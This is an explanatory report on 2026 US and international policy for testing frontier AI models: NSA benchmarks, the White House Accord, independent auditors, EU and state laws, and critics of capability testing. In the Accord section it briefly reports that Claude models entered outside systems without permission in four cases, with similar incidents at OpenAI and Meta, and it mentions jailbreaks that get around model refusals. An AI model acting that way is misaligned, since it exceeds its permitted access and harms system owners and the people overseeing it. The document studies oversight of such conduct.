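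The talks serve a second purpose, because the NSA wants to buy and use the best models as well as test them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The article says the agency is taking "a key role" in the testing programme. The NSA is also planning its largest reorganisation in at least a decade, with one of five new organisations devoted to AI. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, had already revived the elite hacking unit Tailored Access Operations, which the plan puts under a new director for global intelligence. The unit would receive a significantly larger budget, according to a former official cited in Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década*.

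Supporters can argue that this experience helps, because people who break into foreign networks know which abilities would help an attacker. But it also creates a conflict of interest when a model finds an unknown flaw during a test. The NSA's defenders will want the software maker to fix the flaw, while its hackers may want to use it. The defenders can send the flaw to the clearinghouse, but Trump's order does not require the NSA to send every flaw it finds.

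The agency's *Super Intelligence Security Center* tests the security of the government's own AI systems rather than testing models for dual-use capabilities. It began in 2023 as the AI Security Center, with a mandate that included "evaluation methodology", according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. The centre now describes its work as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". It aims to find weaknesses in those systems and promote good security practices among the military, intelligence agencies and defence companies.

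Political disputes can cut off even the most expert security agency from the models it needs to examine. Three weeks after Trump signed the order, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over the company's place in the government's supply chain (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyber attacks and defence.

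### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of coordinating AI policy more broadly. Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what responsibility the federal government should have for AI. Its charter also directs it to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and to suggest improvements under existing law. The administration can extend the group's work or transfer its functions to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

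The task force first met on 15 October and formally established itself for 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Its members formed committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, leads the work on incidents, which includes a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and about jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals.

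The task force also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, will lead the study. The members agreed to address biosecurity and the control of models as well as cybersecurity, so their work will cover more than section 3 of the June order does. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

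The task force coordinates other agencies and has no announced testing laboratory. However, one of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, has said the government should not rely on companies' own accounts of their safety work. Members are considering how officials could verify those accounts independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Independent checks could create more work for security agencies, CAISI or private auditors.

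By early December the force had not published its risk report. At a meeting with AI companies on 3 December, its members repeated a narrower government assessment about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They said recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The statement may reassure banks and software makers, but it contains no evidence they can check.

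### Objections to secrecy

Critics object that the order has no public definition of a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order left the term undefined, and that narrow criteria could exclude dangerous models. A small developer may not know whether to approach the government, and Congress can't tell whether the threshold is low enough to cover ordinary coding tools or high enough to exclude almost everything.

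Defenders of secrecy can reply that a company could avoid attention by training its model to score just below a published threshold, and that a foreign service could use a list of covered models to decide which ones to steal. They can also point out that the order lets developers ask about a model before they finish it. These are reasonable arguments for keeping the questions and exact scores secret. But officials could describe the kinds of attack they are worried about, and the action that follows a high score, without publishing the questions.

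Secrecy also leaves few people able to find mistakes. A classified benchmark can have wrong answers, unrealistic tasks or weak elicitation, just like a public one. Section 3 requires consultation within the executive branch but provides for no outside review. Members of Congress with access to classified information could examine the process, and the agencies could ask cleared scientists to repeat the tests. Those checks could work without publication, but the order does not require them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that claims about AI safety should rest on "verifiable evidence" rather than "institutional faith". One proposed way to supply that evidence is to use outside assessors.

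A secret store of test data also creates a risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Security agencies have more experience than most organisations in guarding such material, but they would also hold more of it in one place.

Some critics want to force disclosure through the courts. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. Agencies may withhold properly classified information, so a lawsuit is unlikely to expose the NSA's benchmark. The framework is harder to withhold, since officials have implied that at least some of it is unclassified. To withhold the unclassified parts, an agency would need another legal ground, such as protecting a company's trade secrets or the government's internal deliberations. The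 deliberations ground is weaker for a finished policy than for a draft. A successful lawsuit might therefore reveal how companies submit models but not how the NSA judges them.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues that designation is not truly voluntary. A developer can decline to give the government early access, he wrote, but it "can't decline the label" or see or contest the benchmark behind it. The order's text supports much of this, since it leaves the decision to the NSA's director and provides no appeal.

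The reply is that the label creates no legal duty. A designated company may still refuse access and release its model, and clause (c) rules out using section 3 as a licensing system. The NSA also needs a copy of a model to test it, so a developer can usually avoid a pre-release label by withholding the model from the agency. The developer has much less control after release, when the agency can buy access or download the weights.

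But a label can have consequences that the order doesn't mention. Customers and insurers may avoid a product that the NSA considers dangerous. The government is also a large customer, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that companies were already pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts when the framework appeared. Lawmakers quoted in the same coverage called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". For example, by July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, even though the June order contains no power to do so. A company that saw this may doubt that it can safely refuse a voluntary request.

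## The case for independent assessors and legal duties

Supporters of independent assessment object to two features of the American system. The NSA both sets the cyber threshold and decides which models cross it, and developers choose whether to submit a model for testing. These critics want an outside body to run or check the tests, and many also want laws requiring developers to take part.

An agency that assesses its own work can easily miss its mistakes. When testing is voluntary, developers have the strongest reason to keep outsiders away if their own test results look alarming.

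Other industries rarely leave safety claims to the seller. Drug companies can't certify their own medicines, and outside accountants check the books of public companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). According to the memo, claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests that developers run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This is true of most of the claims the public can read, but it overlooks the work of CAISI and UK AISI.

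### Federal research centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to divide the work under Executive Order 14409:

1. The Defense Department designates several federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors.
2. A centre assesses the developer's model before any agency rules on it.
3. Federal agencies with security clearances read the assessment and make the final decision.
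4. NIST, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA, publishes the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

A federally funded research and development centre does long-term technical work for a government sponsor, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it. These centres often handle secret data and are generally not allowed to compete with private firms for ordinary contracts. The federation names four such centres. MITRE's National Security Engineering Center designs and tests military systems, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing works on codes and computing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory develops sensors, communications and cyber defences, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studies software security.

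The centres' sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on developers for money and gain nothing from a particular result. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would add delay and cost, but it thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem because the order sets a 30-day limit.

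The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors all four, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that told the NSA its benchmark was wrong would be criticising a client. The federation counts these existing relationships as an advantage, and they probably would help the centres find technical errors. They would help less if officials wanted a particular answer.

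The plan also might not tell the public more about the tests. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A research centre could find a serious error in a classified benchmark and report it only to the agencies that wrote the benchmark.

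The trusted-partner criteria would be public. At present a company has no published standard to meet, even though early access could give it a head start on competitors as well as attackers. The federation wants the criteria to be based on an organisation's function, so a company might qualify because it runs a regional power grid or maintains a program that thousands of hospitals use. If officials turned it down, it could at least point to the criterion it had met.

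### The FedRAMP model

The federation compares its plan with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government checks the security of cloud services, which are software and storage that run on a supplier's computers. In the traditional process, the supplier must meet a set of security controls from NIST's public catalogue, such as encryption and limits on who can log in. The supplier hires an accredited assessor to test the controls and write a report. A federal agency then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and other agencies can reuse the assessment.

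Assessors gradually took on work that officials had done by reviewing documents. According to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP PMO to Revamp Program's Cloud Tech Assessment Process*, an earlier reform required suppliers seeking "FedRAMP Ready" status to have an assessor evaluate their system instead of sending paperwork to the programme's office. The programme has since introduced a faster process called 20x. Will (2026) reported in November, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full version of 20x at "Class C", the level closest to the old "moderate" one. That certificate covers how well Perplexity protects government data, not whether the models behind the service could help an attacker.

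FedRAMP separates the assessor from the agency that decides, and the federation wants to copy this. But cloud suppliers volunteer for FedRAMP because certification lets them sell to the government, while a developer gets no such reward for learning that its model is a covered frontier model. A cloud supplier can also read the controls before its assessment, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified. The comparison therefore supports separating the two roles more strongly than it supports expecting developers to volunteer.

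### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The administration has accepted a role for outside auditors, but it lets companies choose them. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

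- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in ways nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

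The companies had practical reasons to promise better controls. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

Under the Accord, the external auditor judges whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is different from measuring a dual-use capability, because a developer could pass the audit with a model that is extremely good at breaking into computers, provided the developer had noticed the ability and its controls worked.

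According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method, and two companies could both announce clean audits after very different amounts of scrutiny.

Members of Trump's task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled the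 minimum standards.

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but the government can't fine a company that misses them. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted, though, that it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law.

### What an auditor can see

A government tester such as CAISI tries to find out what a model can do. An auditor with access to a company's records can also check how the company trained and tested the model. Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model in March, trains it for another month and releases it in April. CAISI will have tested the March version, not the one released. An auditor could read the training logs, see that the later training included hacking exercises and ask whether anyone repeated the tests.

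An auditor could also look for alarming internal test results that were missing from the published report. It could check that the filters described in the report were running on the real service, find out which employees could switch them off, and examine how the company's staff used a model before its release. Testers can't learn much of this by asking the model questions.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a draft that preceded the state's final law, shows what such access might involve. The auditor would get all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. It would have to assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The company could require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes or copies,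 which would protect trade secrets but slow a careful audit.

Private auditors' advantage comes from their access to records, and a government tester with the same legal rights could examine the same logs. Private auditors also usually lack the secret intelligence needed to measure how much a model would help foreign attackers.

### Legal duties in Europe and the American states

Such access depends on the company's consent unless a law requires it. The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's old order.

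A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign its safety chapter generally have to bring in independent external evaluators as well as run their own tests. They may go without external evaluators if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find qualified ones. Companies that don't sign may show their compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign, although it later signed Trump's Accord.

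The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself when it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer has complied, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

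There is little public evidence so far of how the Commission uses these powers. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). That was two months before the Commission could fine anyone for refusing. The agreement shows that European officials can get access to a leading American model when its developer is willing, but not what would happen if a developer refused.

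American states began by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but neither has a clear way to check that developers follow them, according to the law firm Akerman. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit as well. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from documenting safety work to verifying it.

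The Illinois law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, was above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and sends it to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

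The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyber attack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The engrossed text excludes information that people could already find elsewhere in a similar form, an exclusion close to the idea of uplift.

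Illinois separates the auditor from the developer, but it lets each developer set much of the standard by writing its own safety framework and choosing its own capability thresholds. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow that framework. A developer could set a threshold so high that no current model reached it, and the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework.

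California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI models and systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

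An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write the auditors' standards. A California State Assembly analysis describes a minimum level for meeting legal requirements and an advanced level for companies that went well beyond them. That version came closer to the principle that neither the developer nor the assessor should set the standard.

| Law | Who tests or audits | What triggers it | Penalty |
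|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the AI Office or its experts can also test | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | More than 10^26 training operations and revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
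| California SB 813 | An independent verification organisation | The developer's choice | None for declining an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state registry | No duty on developers to seek an audit | None for declining an audit |

A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. That is probably less than a thorough audit of a large developer would cost. The bad publicity from skipping a compulsory audit might worry the company more than the fine.

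Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong objections to state laws that regulate AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law.

### What private evaluators supply

Illinois may have trouble finding auditors for AI developers by 2028. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. Accountants know how to check a company's controls, but few can draw out a model's full hacking ability. AI evaluators have that skill but usually lack the accountants' training, so an audit team will probably need both.

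Private groups already supply some of the missing expertise. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete without help, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, writes biology tests with the help of practising virologists. RAND, a policy research organisation, has run trials in which teams planned biological attacks with and without a language model. RAND also runs federally funded research centres, though the Federation of American Scientists did not include them among its four candidates.

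Scale AI sells training data and evaluations. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) chose it as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Four months later Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company. The engrossed Illinois text bars financial interests between a developer and its auditor, so Meta could not hire Scale under it. Google could, but it would be showing an unreleased model to a company nearly half-owned by a rival.

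### Can an assessor paid by the developer be independent?

The main objection to private assessors is that the company they judge usually pays them. An assessor that finds serious problems may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. It can please the client without lying, by running fewer test attempts, accepting a weak setup or describing a worrying result as inconclusive.

Pollution auditing offers good evidence for this concern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%.

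The researchers then changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped.

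The Illinois draft deals with only part of this problem. It bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another one next year. California's registry may exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest, but registered auditors can still want repeat business.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse is much closer to the Gujarat experiment. A federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. The Federation prefers this to a new independent testing agency because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to political pressure. The plan's weakness is that companies would opt in to the fees. If they can also opt out, a developer that fears a strict auditor can leave.

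Nonprofit evaluators can refuse payment from developers, as METR says it has done for its evaluations, but developers still control access to their models. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may get less time with the next model, or none. A nonprofit that depends on donors who fear AI may also face pressure to find danger.

Repeating some of the tests would help with all of these motives, as it did in Gujarat. This would be harder for AI than for smoke, because a model's score depends so much on the setup. A second team would need a legal right to see the first team's setup and records as well as the model. The European Commission comes closest to having such a power, since it can appoint its own experts and fine a developer that refuses them access. But it decides case by case whether to use that power, and the AI Act does not require it to check every new model.

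## The case against resting policy on capability tests

Supporters of testing disagree about whether CAISI, the NSA or outside auditors should test AI models, but they all want the results to guide policy. Some critics doubt that the results should guide policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's danger depends mostly on where and how people use it. David Sacks and Christopher Koopman worry that testing gives the government control over releases. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, think capability tests are displacing the stricter methods that engineers use to make weapons and power stations safe.

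### Harm depends on the setting

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than an impending superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who wants to break into a large company. He uses a model to search social media for employees who have posted personal details, write each of them a convincing email, and exploit the accounts of those who give away their passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. This is true of writing the email, which a marketing department might also request, but doubtful for exploiting the accounts. The criminal plan exists only in the program that joins the steps together, not in the requests the model receives.

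A model that writes persuasive emails is equally useful to advertisers and fraudsters, and the damage depends on the target's spam filters, browsers and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why developers can't train a model to refuse every harmful request. It also shows the limits of what a government can learn from a capability test. They therefore want officials to measure the balance between attack and defence in each field, as well as what a model could do for an attacker.

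### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do, after allowing for existing defences. Uplift leaves out those defences, so it covers only part of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. The table summarises how the paper applies the method to models that find software flaws.

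| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states could automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | What can attackers do without the model? | They already have free search tools, and they need only one flaw that works |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Defenders scan their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws and use several layers of protection |
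| Marginal risk | What does the model add? | The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model |
| New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't sharply change the balance |

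They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. None of those six could therefore show an increase in risk on its own, though the gaps didn't make them wrong.

The low estimate is now out of date. Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in 2026, which casts doubt on the assumption in the last row. The steps are still useful because they draw attention to how quickly hospitals and software makers can fix the flaws such a model finds.

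In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position by pointing to fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer usually leaves a skilled person to turn the flaw into an attack, and CAISI's ExploitBench results show that recent models can do some of that work too.

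The two men don't expect an easy transition. They recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI could upset the balance again and put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

### Stronger defences and monitoring after release

Kapoor and Narayanan propose building resilience instead, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against cyber attacks, they would fund AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and utilities, and reward experts who report flaws, including those outside technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. These defences work whichever AI model an attacker uses,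 and many also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor how people use AI after release, require reports of harmful incidents, and give legal protection to whistleblowers and outside researchers. They say little is known about how attackers use AI, and the best-known incident database depends on what journalists happen to cover. Trump's task force is already working on incident reporting, though mainly for breaches and jailbreaks at AI laboratories.

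Supporters of testing reply that defenders need advance warning. A test before release can give software makers time to repair flaws before attackers get the model, whereas an incident report comes too late to help the first victim. Anthropic gave defenders such a head start with Mythos. The fourth step of the marginal-risk method is also hard to complete without testing the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. Their own proposals include early-warning systems, and they think voluntary tests before release could, if "done well", give defenders more time. They object mainly to governments using the results to keep models away from the public. They estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so such restrictions would soon fail or have to become much harsher.

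An early warning also does little for a defender who can't act on it. A rural hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer issues software fixes, and four weeks' notice won't change that. But resilience is also hard to put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in it, and they blame a federal government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate agencies. Better defences may prevent more harm than testing, but testing is easier to start because it needs the cooperation of only a few companies, while better defences require thousands of organisations to spend money.

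### Testing as a brake on release

Sacks objects to the delay. When he phoned Trump to oppose the first draft of the June order, he reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become an informal licence, which a company would need in practice even though no law required it (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Sacks said in June that an "FDA for AI" could make America lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A 90-day wait, as in the first draft, would equal a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day wait would equal a ninth to a sixth. These fractions probably overstate how much of the lead would be lost, because a developer can keep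 using a model for its own research while the public waits.

Delays could also pile up. Neil Chilson, Koopman's colleague at the Abundance Institute, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a tester that kept each model for 90 days would have about six at a time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit. Companies had wanted only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

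Sacks accepts some testing. He welcomed the 30-day version and said officials meant it only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He told Fox Business that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". But someone has to test a model to learn whether it has made such a leap, so his position depends on at least a quick test of many models that turn out to be ordinary.

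Koopman points out that a developer can't decline the NSA's label. This suggests how a test could become a licence without a new law, since officials could cite the label when using some other power against the company.

The government did restrict access to two companies' models that summer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps and the unpublished framework together amount to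 de facto licensing. The think tank usually sides with Democrats, but on this point it agrees with critics on the right.

These events support Sacks's prediction better than his explanation. The administration didn't finish the testing framework until August, so neither decision resulted from it. Officials evidently had the power to stop a release without a formal testing process, and they would still have it if Congress abolished testing.

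Frazier and Rozenshtein use this kind of danger to defend the order. They accept that it could delay releases, let officials favour certain companies and become a model for compulsory rules. But they argue that without a settled process, the government will still get access to models, on terms that officials invent case by case. They also argue that after a major AI attack, a White House under pressure would rush to write much harsher rules. They published this a week before Trump signed the order, and officials still decided case by case afterwards, which weakens their argument. A voluntary framework that outsiders cannot read may not restrain the people who run it.

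One remedy is to write the power into law and limit it. The Center for American Progress suggests Congress could let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, a right to go to court and perhaps a congressional veto. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues that cyber capability can be tested well enough to support a legal threshold, and that the executive order's main flaw is that it leaves testing voluntary. Compulsory tests would give companies rules to rely on, but they would bring the government closer to the approval system that Sacks opposes. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CyberScoop that he supports testing but does not want the administration to use it to punish companies for political reasons.

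Sacks would rely on market pressure and on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose defective product harms them. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would override liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union is also extending strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless.

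Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it compensates victims only after the harm is done. A hospital that sued a developer after an attack would have to show that the attackers had used its model and that the model was defective, which could be very hard if they were never caught. An attack on a power grid could also cost more than the developer could pay. Testing would help because a court could use the records to establish what the company knew before it released the model.

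### Lower standards for ordinary safety and military use

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that companies and AI safety groups have used speculative catastrophes and a supposed arms race with China to justify putting AI into military systems before anyone has shown that it is safe enough.

Part of the dispute concerns the word "threshold". The NSA uses it for a level of capability, whereas in safety engineering a risk threshold is a level of danger above which somebody must act, and it depends on how much harm society will accept from a particular use. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West believe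 that AI developers now estimate the risk and also decide whether it is acceptable.

Engineers often express the required reliability as a Safety Integrity Level. A system at level 1, the lowest, may fail in up to one in ten of the emergencies it is meant to handle. At level 4 it may fail in at most one in 10,000. To show level 4 reliability by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. A benchmark of a few hundred questions can't provide that evidence, however well the model scores.

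The setting in which a model is used also matters. Aviation officials certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements; they have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model might be unable to give useful help with making a pathogen but still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. An official who called the model "safe" after the pathogen test would be overlooking the second danger.

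Khlaaf and West blame this confusion partly on borrowed terms. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. AI companies have used the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving its probability.

Khlaaf and West's main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating AI models in defence. They say it adopted capability evaluations instead of established safety methods, and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They think UK AISI takes a similar approach. The Task Force Lima example suggests a change of method, but they acknowledge that few details of the new unit's testing are public. They don't show that concern about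 rare weapons caused the change, or that accidents followed.

They would return to conventional safety engineering. For each military use, engineers would list the hazards, trace how faults could combine to cause an accident, and show that the whole system met a risk threshold set through democratic debate.

Supporters of dual-use testing can reply that it addresses misuse, which conventional safety engineering mostly doesn't. A soldier needs a system that works nearly every time, but a criminal may need only one success, so evidence that a system is safe for its intended user reveals little about what a thief could do with it. Khlaaf and West themselves accept that capability evaluations can be constructive if testers adapt systematic safety thinking to them.

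This reply works only if officials separate the two kinds of test. Biden's 2024 memorandum separated them, but Trump has replaced it, and CAISI's small staff now works on both. The reply also doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the June order, a few officials set the cyber threshold in secret, without public input.

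## What a rigorous test must contain, and how much can be public

Supporters and critics of capability testing both need accurate scores, even though they disagree about who should test models and what officials should do with the results. Several widely used tests have had faulty marking, loopholes or questions that were already in the models' training data. Government measurement bodies have set out much of what a sound test needs but have not settled how much of a test to publish. Publication helps outsiders find mistakes, but it also means models can be trained on the answers.

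### From a claim to a report

A test starts with a specific claim that the result could contradict, such as "this model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software without expert help". "This model is dangerous at hacking" is too vague to test. For deliberate misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), builds the claim from a "threat profile", its term for a threat model. Testers who don't state a claim first can run a convenient benchmark and decide afterwards what it measured.

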